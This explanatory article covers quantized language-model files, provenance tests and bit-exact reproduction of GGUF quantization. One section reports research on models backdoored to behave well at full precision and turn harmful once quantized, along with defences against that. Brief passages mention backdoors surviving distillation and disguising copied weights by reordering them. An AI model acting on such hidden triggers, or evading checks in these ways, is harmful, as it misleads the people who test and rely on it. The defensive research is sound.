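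The 4-bit floating-point formats use unevenly spaced values. Each code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and the program multiplies that value by the block's scale. The two common versions are MXFP4, which has blocks of 32 weights and power-of-two scales, and NVFP4, which has blocks of 16, finer scales and one more scale for the whole tensor. With an 8-bit scale and N weights per block, each weight takes up 4 + 8/N bits on average, or 4.25 for blocks of 32 and 4.5 for blocks of 16. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) tested block sizes from 4 to 256 on four language models and found that larger blocks turn more small weights into zeros. At the largest size, 35 to 46% of the nonzero weights became zero, which also erased their signs. llama.cpp supports both formats (*Llamas on the Web*, 2026), so a GGUF file can contain them too.

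### Does every byte change?

Quantization leaves some of a model's numbers unchanged. llama.cpp normally does not quantize one-dimensional tensors, such as the normalization weights that rescale the values passing between layers. These tensors are small, so quantizing them would save almost no space.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 141 of the 339 tensors (42%) are normalization or bias tensors, but they hold only about 333,000 of the model's 7.6 billion weights, or less than 0.005%. Each of the 28 layers has two normalization tensors and three bias tensors (numbers the layer adds to its results), and there is one more normalization tensor at the end. When Liu and Tsai tried and failed to reproduce a published Q4_K_M file of this model, several of their attempts still matched it in exactly 141 tensors. Presumably these were the ones that llama.cpp doesn't quantize.

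An investigator can compare the canonical digests of such tensors with those of a suspected source, even though usually GGUF stores them as 32-bit floats and the developer's release uses bfloat16. A match in all 141 would be strong evidence of a common origin, but it wouldn't always identify the exact source, because fine-tuned versions of a model often keep these tensors unchanged. AWQ can also alter normalization weights when it builds its factors into them.

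Some bytes also match by chance. A byte has 256 possible values, so two unrelated 4-gigabyte files of random bytes would match at about 16 million positions. Counting matching bytes is therefore a poor test unless the count is far above that level.

File hashes still fail as provenance evidence because changing a single bit changes the hash. In one of Liu and Tsai's comparisons, two quantized copies of the same model, made on different types of computer, had different hashes even though more than 99.8% of their bytes matched.

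### Converting back and quantizing twice

A quantized file can be converted back to 16-bit, which some programs require. The file returns to roughly its original size, but the weights keep their rounded values. The first weight in the worked block stays at 0.10 instead of returning to 0.12. The new file's hash matches neither the source file's nor the quantized file's.

The rounding is still detectable after the weights are decoded. A group of 32 weights decoded from Q4_K can have at most 16 different values, which are evenly spaced except for small rounding differences. In a real bfloat16 model, 32 neighbouring weights usually have 30 or more different values. An investigator can therefore check in minutes whether a "full-precision" upload is really a converted 4-bit file. If the conversion was to 32 bits, a canonical digest of the decoded numbers can link the upload to the particular quantized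 file it came from.

People also quantize files that are already quantized, sometimes because they want a smaller version and the source is no longer online. Suppose someone quantizes the worked block with the scale 0.1 and then converts the result with the Q4_0 rule. The weight 0.33 first becomes 0.30. The second step divides 0.30 by −0.0875, gets −3.43 and rounds to −3, which decodes to 0.26. Applying the Q4_0 rule directly to 0.33 gives −4, which decodes to 0.35. The total squared error of the block is 0.0082 after two steps, about twice the 0.0040 from direct quantization. llama-quantize requantizes only if the user sets a special option, because the loss of quality can be severe.

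Requantization adds a step to the model's lineage that the final file may not record. Someone who tries to reproduce the file directly from the full-precision source will get different codes, even with the right software and settings, and could wrongly conclude that the file came from a different model. Some combinations are harmless, such as decoding a Q8_0 file to 32-bit numbers and quantizing it to Q8_0 again. The largest code in each nonzero block is still 127 or −127, so the program normally finds the same scale and codes.

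### When the low-precision file is the original

Some developers train or fine-tune a model to work with rounded weights, then publish only the low-precision version. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4. Developers of inference software can also add formats for particular models. *Llamas on the Web* reports that llama.cpp gained a 1-bit format, with one scale for every 128 weights, to support the Bonsai family of models.

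If a developer publishes only a low-precision file, that file is the original for provenance. The developer may have a more precise copy from training, but outsiders can't compare anything with it. A 16-bit version on a sharing platform is then a later conversion. Converting from MXFP4 is normally exact, because each value is a simple number times a power of two, which bfloat16 can represent without rounding. The canonical digests of the two versions would match, although the 16-bit file is almost four times as large. A registry that treats the largest file as the source would wrongly list the 16-bit version as the original.

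## Same bytes, same behaviour and same origin are different claims

A 16-bit conversion of gpt-oss holds the same numbers as OpenAI's file, but in different bytes. A 4-bit copy of an ordinary model holds different numbers but usually gives similar answers. People call both copies "the same model". They could mean the bytes of a file, the numbers in it, the model's behaviour or its history, and evidence about one can be worthless as evidence about another.

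### Four relations

Two files have the same bytes if they have the same length and the same byte at every position. Comparing their hashes tests this.

A and B have equal numbers if every tensor in A has the same shape and values as its counterpart in B after a program decodes both files and converts their tensor names and layouts to one convention. A canonical digest tests this.

They have equal function if they give the same output for every input. The input x of a language model is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token t that could come next. Equal function therefore means

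P_A(t | x) = P_B(t | x) for every x and every t

Model descent can be drawn as a graph in which each node is a particular set of weights and each arrow is a derivation step, such as fine-tuning or quantization, that produced one set from another. B descends from A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. Much of this graph is missing from public records. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage.

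Files with the same bytes contain the same weights, but they are only guaranteed to behave the same if the same program runs them with the same vocabulary and settings. Patodiya tested two community files of deepseek-coder-6.7B that lacked a chat template, the pattern that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Ollama used a generic template instead, and the models solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the correct template, they solved 98 and 101.

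None of the other three relations proves descent. If two people quantize the same source in the same way, their files can have identical bytes even though neither file descends from the other.

### Approximately the same behaviour

Quantization nearly always changes a model's function a little, so in practice people ask whether two models behave almost the same. A common measure of the difference between two output distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

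D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' next-word distributions is zero if the distributions are identical. If a source model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its quantized copy gives them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.023. Two models are approximately equivalent on a set of inputs S, with tolerance ε, if the average divergence over S is at most ε.

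A claim of approximate equivalence is incomplete without S and ε. Suppose a quantized model matches its source exactly on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and has a divergence of 5 on the remaining one. The average divergence is 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. A test that used only the rare kind of prompt would give an average of 5. Testing every input is infeasible, because a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 6 × 10⁵¹ possible ten-token inputs.

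Some quantized models have passed one test and failed another. In Patodiya's survey, a 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of 15 screening tasks, enough to count as healthy, but only 10 of 49 other programming tasks. A 4-bit version solved 28 of those 49. A test that only measures fluency can also miss a loss of knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantized models could still define words. It advises users to assume that models with up to about two billion weights lose some knowledge of what words mean below 4 bits, even if they still write fluently.

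Approximate equivalence is also not transitive. If three models answer a yes-or-no question with probabilities of "yes" of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.020 from the first to the second, 0.023 from the second to the third, and 0.087 from the first to the third. With a tolerance of 0.03, each model is equivalent to the next, but the first is not equivalent to the last. For small changes, divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so ten equal steps in the same direction can produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step. An organisation that compares each new version only with the previous one could approve every step and end up with a very different model.

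If model B descends from A and C descends from B, then C descends from A, whatever inputs anyone tests. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Models don't have passports* that a derivation either occurred or did not, whereas similarity is a matter of degree and may fade as people modify a model. Descent also has a direction. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Witness Overlap* that many provenance tests rely on symmetric evidence, such as the similarity of two models' weights. Such evidence can show that two models are related, but not which came first.

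### Different numbers, same function

A model's function can stay the same even if all its numbers change. Take a hidden unit in a simple neural network. It multiplies its input by one weight, applies the function relu, and multiplies the result by a second weight. Relu leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With the weights 3 and 2, the unit computes 2·relu(3x). With the weights 1 and 6, it computes 6·relu(x). Both give 6x if x is positive and zero if it is negative, so the two versions agree on every input although they have no weight in common. In general, for any positive c,

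v·relu(wx) = (v/c)·relu(cwx)

This equation fails for the smoother functions that most current language models use instead of relu. But these models usually multiply the function's result by a second value that depends linearly on the input, so doubling the weights that produce the second value and halving the weights applied to the product doesn't change the output.

Hidden units can also change places. A layer adds up the contributions of its units, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. To reorder the units, a program moves the rows of the matrix that feeds them and the columns of the matrix that reads them in the same way. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, all with the same function. (On a real computer, reordering a sum can change the last digits of the result because of rounding.)

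Reordering or rescaling a model's weights changes their canonical digest, unless the digest's rules happen to undo the change. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone can use these changes to disguise a copied model from simple weight comparisons without affecting its outputs.

Two source models that compute the same function can also behave differently after quantization. Reordering hidden units changes which weights share a block, and therefore which scale they get. In the simple 4-bit scheme with codes from −7 to 7, a weight of 0.04 rounds to zero if its block also contains a weight of 0.70, but keeps its value if it is the largest weight in its block.

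### Reproductions, merges and students

The table compares seven models with an original.

| Second model | Bytes | Numbers | Function | Descends from the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | equal | equal | equal | yes |
| Copy with a new name in its metadata | different | equal | equal | yes |
| Copy with reordered hidden units | different | different | equal apart from rounding | yes |
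| 4-bit quantized copy | different | different | usually similar | yes |
| Independent reproduction | different | different | similar on some inputs | no |
| Merge of the original with other models | different | different | similar on some inputs | yes |
| Student trained to imitate the original | different | different | similar on some inputs | disputed |

OpenLLaMA is a reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models that uses the same architecture, but its developers trained the weights from scratch on public data. Liu and colleagues ran OpenLLaMA and the chat version of Llama 2 on the same texts, found groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and measured how well the groups' activity correlated between the models. OpenLLaMA scored 0.21. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, scored 0.92. These scores fit the models' histories. Each score is the highest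 among 4,096 pairs of groups, so even 0.21 may overstate the resemblance.

Other pairs are harder to tell apart. Vicuna, which descends from Llama 2, scored only 0.60 against the chat version. The 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, which need not share any weights, scored 0.54. A score in this range could reflect either descent or a single developer using similar data and methods for both models.

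Merging combines the weights of several models, usually without further training. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, all mainstream methods are linear or nearly linear for each tensor. With three parents, the merged tensor is approximately

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + a₃W₃

This model has three incoming arrows in the graph, so "which model does it come from?" has three correct answers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a set of true ancestors among the candidates, which can be empty or have several members. Liu and colleagues tested EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models, and it scored 0.96, 0.84 and 0.96 against its parents. But all three parents are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so they already resemble one another. A merge of only two of them would probably have scored high against the third too.

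Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In the classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student can start from random weights, in which case none of its weights are copied from the teacher. A looser method trains the student on a large amount of text generated by the teacher. In both cases the teacher shaped the student's weights, but whether the student counts as a descendant depends on the definition.

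### Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution

Cisco, the networking company, proposed a definition in 2026. Its Model Provenance Constitution accompanies a tool for comparing models that it released in April. It defines provenance as the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights, and it links two models if at least one of five conditions holds:

- direct descent, where training started from the other model's trained weights
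- indirect descent, through distillation from a teacher
- mechanical transformation, such as quantization, pruning, merging or format conversion
- identity, meaning a byte-for-byte copy
- transitivity, meaning any chain of these

It also lists eight kinds of resemblance that don't count on their own:

- an independent reproduction, such as OpenLLaMA and Llama 2
- different sizes in the same family, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B
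- models of the same family trained from scratch on different data, such as T5 and mT5
- separate training runs with the same random seed
- similar architectures that different teams arrived at independently
- matching dimensions by coincidence
- a shared vocabulary
- a shared training objective

These exclusions prevent serious mistakes. If a shared architecture were enough, a licence for one model could seem to cover every model with the same design, and a security warning about Llama 2 would wrongly extend to OpenLLaMA. Cisco's own tool relies on weaker evidence than the Constitution requires. Its first stage classifies pairs with identical architecture specifications as related before comparing any weights, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

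The exclusion for different sizes holds only when the models were trained separately, because developers sometimes make a small model out of a large one. Meta produced the 1-billion-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, then training the results with the help of larger models' outputs. Those small models descend from the Llama 3.1 model under two of the five conditions.

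Descent is transitive and has no cut-off. If someone merges a model half-and-half with an unrelated one, then merges the result the same way with five more unrelated models in turn, the original contributes only 1/64 of the final weights, but the result still counts as a descendant. This is reasonable because descent is a historical fact, but a licensor or security team can't tell from descent alone how much of the original is left.

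The Constitution's most questionable choice concerns students. Chang and colleagues, whose authors include members of Cisco's staff, explain that formal distillation creates a provenance link but that training on synthetic data (text or other data generated by a model) "currently" does not. The mathematics makes this line hard to defend. Let P be the teacher's distribution for the next token and Q the student's. Distillation minimises

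−Σ P(t) ln Q(t)

Training on the teacher's text instead minimises −ln Q(t) for a single token t that the teacher chose. If the teacher sampled t from P, the average of this loss is exactly the distillation formula. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Distillation gives the student all three numbers at once, while a student trained on text sees one token at a time, in roughly those proportions over many examples. Text gives a noisier signal, but on average it pushes the student's weights in the same direction. The match is no longer exact if the developer filters the text, for instance by keeping only correct answers.

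Other organisations do not make this distinction. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, defines distillation as training on another model's outputs and lists synthetic data generation among its methods. It adds that people who distil a model without permission often have access only to its outputs. Under the Constitution, a competitor's model trained on millions of answers from another company's model might therefore have no provenance link to that model, while a model that a company distilled from its own with full access to the probabilities would have one.

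The best argument for Cisco's line is that the web is full of text written by language models. If training on any of it created a link, most new models would count as descendants of ChatGPT and the label would be useless. Requiring a minimum amount of synthetic data for a link would avoid this, but any particular minimum would be arbitrary. Cisco also prefers to err towards calling models independent, because a false link can lead to an unjustified accusation.

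Even so, the two halves of the rule are inconsistent. If descent means inheriting weights, distillation shouldn't count, because the student may inherit none. If it means that one model influenced another's weights through training, large-scale training on synthetic data should count too. It would be clearer to label each arrow in the graph to distinguish inherited weights from training on a model's outputs. Chang and colleagues come close to this by listing "model-mediated training influence" as a category separate from weight provenance. Moving distillation into that category would give descent a precise meaning while still recording the influence.

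Their study of NVIDIA's Nemotron models suggests why the influence is worth recording. Some Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models. Others started from weights that NVIDIA trained itself, though NVIDIA says it has used Qwen to generate synthetic data. Chang and colleagues looked for the models most similar to those with NVIDIA's own weights. Qwen models made up 11.9% of the nearest neighbours by weights, almost exactly their 12.0% share of the catalogue. They made up 20.4% of the nearest neighbours by behaviour, against an expected 14.9%, but that comparison used a different catalogue. Synthetic data could explain the behavioural resemblance, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the catalogues or chance could too.

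For a security team, a teacher model's influence on a student could matter more than how the student's origin is labelled. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student during distillation. A team that searched only for inherited weights would miss such a student.

### Faithful copies that don't work

Proving that a copy came from a particular model doesn't guarantee that it behaves like that model. The seven broken Ollama files in Patodiya's survey were all 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights. The survey covered 48 official files of that kind, so about one in seven was useless.

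The files failed silently, loading normally and producing text at the usual speed. When prompted for a function that returns the length of a string, one produced a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what the function does, but not the code that computes the length.

Four of the seven were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and they failed because of the quantizer's settings, which did not include an importance matrix. When Patodiya added one and changed nothing else, the 2-bit version rose from 0 to between 106 and 113 of the 164 tasks, depending on the sample text. Two of the 3-bit versions rose from 0 to between 76 and 89, and the third never got above 30. However, the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked without an importance matrix, so a missing matrix doesn't predict failure by itself.

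Two faithful copies of one source can behave less alike than two unrelated models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The full-precision Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had a perplexity of 11.5, the 2-bit copy made with an importance matrix 14.4, and the 2-bit copy made without one 66,391. Anyone who compared only the outputs of the two 2-bit copies would probably conclude that they came from different models. Patodiya made a related mistake in the first version of the study, comparing the broken files with another publisher's working ones and blaming defective conversion. The working files had been made with an importance matrix, and rebuilding with matching settings corrected the diagnosis.

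Short tests can find such files. Patodiya's 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, and none of the 66 files that passed it and were tested further was non-functional. *Saying, Not Knowing* recommends asking for the meanings of 100 common words or measuring perplexity once. These tests catch a collapse but are too coarse to detect a modest loss of ability.

### Harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization

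The broken files were accidents, but an attacker can also design a model that passes safety tests at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. Egashira and colleagues (ICML 2025) were the first to do this with GGUF, and their attack works even when the person quantizing the model is honest and uses standard software. They tested three language models, nine GGUF number formats and three kinds of harm. The headline gaps between the quantized and full-precision versions were 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

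Provenance checks can't catch this, because every claim about the file's origin is true. The developer's signature on the source is valid, the quantized file was made from that source, and anyone who repeats the quantization gets the same harmful result. Similarly, a quantizer can record which importance matrix they used, but as Liu and Tsai note, the record doesn't show that the matrix is benign. Safety results for a full-precision model therefore can't be assumed to hold for its quantized copies, and anyone who relies on a quantized file needs tests of that file.

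Defences have improved since 2025. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes one that needs no knowledge of the attack. It assumes that the full-precision model behaves well and uses that model to guide repairs to the quantized one.

1. Run the quantized model on some harmless text and record the input z that reaches each layer.
2. Feed the same input to the full-precision version of that layer and compute the difference between the two outputs.
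3. Find the main directions in which these differences lie.
4. Add a small correction that restores the full-precision output along those directions.

The repaired layer computes

f(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))·P

where f_Q and f_F are the quantized and full-precision layers, and P keeps only the chosen directions. Using the same input for both versions matters because it separates the error of one layer from errors that built up in earlier layers.

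Seo and colleagues compared this method with earlier defences. The table shows how often one of the attacks made a quantized model comply with harmful requests, and how each defence changed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Change in MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 91.7% | 91.1% | 0 |
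| Random noise added to the weights | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| FlipGuard | 22.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | +0.9 to +3.2 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% | +0.6 to +2.3 |

Random noise works surprisingly well as a defence, but only in the right amount. With a tenth as much noise, the attack still succeeded 33% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Gemma, and a user who doesn't know what the attack looks like can't easily tell how much is enough. ReQOR avoids this problem and recovers some of the accuracy lost in quantization. The version with 32 directions adds only about 3.2% to the model's memory use. It also worked against a different type of attack that plants a few extreme weights, which the earlier defences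 mostly failed to stop.

These results come from models with three billion weights or fewer, and the tests did not include the GGUF attack by Egashira and colleagues. The repair also needs the full-precision source. Whoever quantizes the model has that source, so the natural time to apply the repair is before publishing the file. Someone who downloads only the finished GGUF file would first have to identify the source and obtain a copy.

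## Checking a quantized file by repeating the quantization

Software has a similar problem. Developers publish source code, but most people run a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler makes from that code. Reading the source doesn't show whether the binary came from it. The reproducible-builds movement makes compilation repeatable, so that anyone can compile the source again and check that the result matches the distributed binary bit for bit. According to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, pass a test in which Debian builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions.

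Many of the differences that prevent an identical rebuild are trivial, such as the build time or a folder name. Debian's *Bug#1113813* (2025) reports an example in llama.cpp. The manual page of one of its tools lists a default number of threads, which the build process took from the machine compiling the program, so computers with different numbers of processors produced different packages. Developers remove such details where they can and otherwise record the build environment so that someone else can recreate it.

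A quantized file is the output of a program, so repeating the quantization should reproduce it. An investigator can quantize the suspected source with the same settings and compare the result's hash with the file's. A match links the file to that source, which comparing the file's hash with the source's own hash cannot do.

### The inputs

A quantized file Q depends on five things:

Q = T(W, recipe, importance matrix, other components; build environment)

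T is the quantization program, and W is its full-precision input file. For GGUF, W is usually a 16-bit file that the publisher of the quantized model converted from the developer's release, so a complete check has to cover that conversion too. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, running the converter twice on a different machine from the publisher's. Both runs reproduced the published 16-bit file bit for bit.

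The recipe gives the number format of every tensor. According to llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation, the user gives the program an input file and the name of a type, such as Q4_K_M, and the program chooses a format for each tensor unless the user overrides its choice. Programs need these formats to read the finished file, so its header must list them, and an investigator can copy the recipe from the header of the file under examination.

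The importance matrix is optional. The other components are the vocabulary, the chat template and the metadata, which the program mostly copies from the input file.

The build environment covers the software release, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor. The release matters because developers sometimes change how the program rounds. For example, compilade's *ggml-quants : weighted rounding algorithms with cumulative search* proposes new rounding methods for several of llama.cpp's formats. If the project adopts them, the same command will produce different codes from the same source. Other details of the computer seem to be irrelevant. Liu and Tsai, for instance, got identical files with six and eight threads.

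Suppose several honest people start with the same W, recipe, importance matrix and other components, but use different build environments. The set of files they could produce is

A = { T(W, recipe, importance matrix, other components; E) : E is a plausible environment }

If A contains only one file, comparing hashes shows whether Q is an honest quantization of W. If A contains several files, a mismatch could mean that someone tampered with Q, or just that whoever made Q used a different computer from the one used for the check.

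### What publishers record

Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers of popular GGUF files give enough information for someone else to repeat the quantization. They picked one file from each of 198 repositories, a Q4_K_M version where there was one, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 megabytes, which contain the header. They also scanned the model cards, where publishers describe their repositories. A repository passed only if it offered the source weights and any importance matrix, and recorded the software release and the build environment.

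| Information available | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any importance matrix, counting weights in the declared base model's repository | 148 |
| The same, counting only full-precision GGUF files in the repository itself | 111 |
| llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type or floating-point setting used for quantization | 0 |
| Everything needed | 0 |

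This result is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the build environment or the release of the quantization program. The `general.quantization_version` field holds the revision of the number format, not the program's release. Even the most careful publisher would therefore have failed the metadata part of the test.

Publishers could have put the information on their model cards, but hardly any did. Of the 19 cards with a llama.cpp release, 18 came from two publishers who use standard templates. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only in connection with running the model. Liu and Tsai also gave 12 AI agents one card each and told them to look for details that would overturn the verdict, but none of the agents found any.

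Some of these files can be reproduced despite the score of zero. An investigator can guess the environment, and a matching hash shows that the guess was good enough. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 sampled files this way, and didn't try most of the others. The protocol is also stricter than necessary for some formats. The environment probably matters for the 154 sampled files whose formats use a scale search. Another 23 were in the simpler formats Q8_0 and Q4_0, and Q8_0 usually gives the same result in any environment.

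Publishers could easily supply most of the missing information. llama-quantize prints its build number, compiler and target platform when it starts, and *Quant Cookers Basic Guide*, a tutorial for people who make quantized files, recommends keeping logs. A publisher could upload the log and add any special compiler settings. This should be even easier for a company like IBM, which could record where its scripts run as part of the automated process that converts, tests and publishes its Granite models, described in IBM's *gguf*.

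### Why two processors disagree

To calculate a·b + c in floating point, a processor normally multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which does the whole calculation and rounds only once. In floating-point contraction, a compiler replaces the separate multiply and add with this instruction.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add the square of 1.11 to 0.123. With separate operations, it gets

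1.11 × 1.11 = 1.2321 → 1.23, then 1.23 + 0.123 = 1.353 → 1.35

With the fused instruction, it gets

1.11 × 1.11 + 0.123 = 1.3551 → 1.36

The scale search adds up squared errors in a similar way and adopts a new scale only if the total is lower than the best so far. If the best total is 1.36, a computer that uses separate operations adopts the new scale, while one that uses the fused instruction keeps the old one. The two computers then store different scales and often different codes.

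Real processors keep about seven digits in this kind of calculation, so ties this close are rare. But the search makes many comparisons. The 1.5-billion-weight model that Liu and Tsai used has about 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K format, or 34 million groups of 32. With around 20 candidates per group, that is roughly 700 million comparisons in which a rounding difference could change the result.

The compiler determines whether operations are contracted, and users rarely notice. Intel (2026) documents three settings for its compiler: "fast" allows contraction across statements, "on" allows it only within a statement, and "off" forbids it. Clang contracts by default, according to *Can Function Inlining Affect Floating Point Outputs?*. GCC also does so for ordinary C and C++ code, as *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021) explains. That article adds that an unrelated change elsewhere in a program can alter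 the result by changing how the compiler arranges the code.

A compiler can only use the fused instruction if the target processor has it. All arm64 processors do, including those in recent Macs. The basic x86 instruction set, used by Intel and AMD processors, does not include it. Newer x86 processors support it, but compilers avoid it by default so that programs also run on older ones. Two people who build llama.cpp with default settings, one on a recent Mac and one on an x86 computer, can therefore get programs that round differently.

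Liu and Tsai quantized the same 16-bit file to four formats on an Apple M4 and an x86 Linux machine, using the same release of llama.cpp and no importance matrix. With default builds, the two computers produced different files for Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS, which all use a scale search. Only the Q8_0 files matched. After they recompiled llama.cpp with `-ffp-contract=off`, the files matched for all four formats.

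Turning contraction off had almost no effect on quality. The Q4_K_M file from the build without contraction had a perplexity of 10.750, against 10.744 for the default build, and this 0.06% increase is within the measurement error. The comparison covered only one model and one format, but there is little reason to expect a large loss elsewhere, since the two builds usually disagree only when candidates are almost equally good.

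The mismatched files had identical headers and differed only in their weights, so cleaning up metadata, which solves many reproducibility problems in ordinary software, wouldn't have helped. About 0.12% of the bytes that hold scales and 0.034% of those that hold codes differed. Liu and Tsai found that the share of differing bytes grew with model size, from 1.5 billion weights to 7 billion and 14 billion. For the two larger models, they compared the two builds on the Mac instead of two computers. For the smallest model, both comparisons had given exactly the same pair of files.

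*Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, from the mobile phone standards organisation 3GPP, describes the same problem. 3GPP's developers reorganised some code and found that the output was no longer bit-identical, because version 14 of Apple's compiler had started to contract floating-point operations by default. They fixed it with the same compiler option.

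### Repeating published files

For a more realistic test, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files that people download. They took a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file from each of four Qwen repositories published by bartowski, who provides the 16-bit source and the importance matrix and names the llama.cpp release. Because llama-quantize writes a local folder path into the header, they compared the hashes of individual tensors instead of whole files.

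The table shows how many tensors matched. The "Card only" column gives the results of using the information on the model card and llama.cpp's standard recipe for the named format. The other columns give the results of using the recipe in the published file's header.

| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, actual recipe | arm64, actual recipe, default build | arm64, actual recipe, contraction off |
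|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

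Liu and Tsai could fully reproduce only one of the eight files from the model card alone. The main obstacle on x86 was that the publisher hadn't followed the standard recipe for the Qwen3.5 models. It had kept some tensors at 32 bits and given others more bits than the standard recipe does, so 75 to 100 tensors in each Q4_K_M file had formats other than those the name implies. Once Liu and Tsai copied the actual recipe, seven of the eight files matched on x86. So did all 23 quantized versions of the 0.8B model, none of which had matched with the standard recipe.

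On arm64, five of the eight files matched after contraction was also turned off. Two of the other three differed from the originals only in a single tensor, where the processors encode blocks of zeros differently, so those files were numerically identical to the originals. Comparing decoded numbers instead of bytes would therefore give seven matches on arm64 as well.

The remaining failure was the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B. The publisher made it with an older release of llama.cpp, which compiled the quantization code with `-march=native`, an option that lets the compiler use every instruction the building machine supports. Inria's *FP_CONTRACT OFF* points out that a compiler may then use the fused instruction for expressions like a·b + c. The quantized file can therefore depend on the publisher's exact processor model. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and contraction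 setting, and the best matched only half the tensors. They also failed to reproduce a Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-1.5B from the same release. Four attempts gave three different results, all honest quantizations, and none matched the published file.

The same option also makes llama.cpp itself harder to reproduce. bmwiedemann (2025) reported in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* that compiling on different machines gave different binaries. The project accepted a patch that drops the option when someone asks for a reproducible build. The patch doesn't help with files people have already published.

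Liu and Tsai also tested one model from another developer, IBM's granite-4.2-3b, and reproduced both its Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files on x86. In total, they reproduced nine of the 11 Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files they tried on x86. If that rate applied generally, a failed attempt would have a likelihood ratio of about 2/11, enough to lower the probability that a file is an honest quantization of a given source from 30% to about 7%.

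That rate is almost certainly too high for most GGUF files. The evidence comes from one preprint, and all 11 files come from a publisher who discloses more than most. If an investigator had to guess so much that only 5% of honest files would match, a failure would lower the 30% probability to just 29%. A match would be nearly conclusive in either case.

### Recomputing the importance matrix

In these trials, Liu and Tsai used the importance matrix that the publisher had uploaded. Many publishers may only say which text they used to compute it, so it would help if an investigator could recompute the matrix from the source model and that text.

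They tried this for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the text linked on its model card and the stated llama.cpp release. The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, with the same token count for each. But the values in every entry differed slightly from the published ones, on both arm64 and x86. The results from the two computers also differed, typically by about 0.002%. Turning off contraction on the Mac changed nothing.

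The likely cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer with three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. An importance matrix contains averages over many thousands of tokens, and programs split such long sums differently on different hardware. The publisher may have used a graphics card, which adds many numbers in parallel, while Liu and Tsai tested only ordinary processors.

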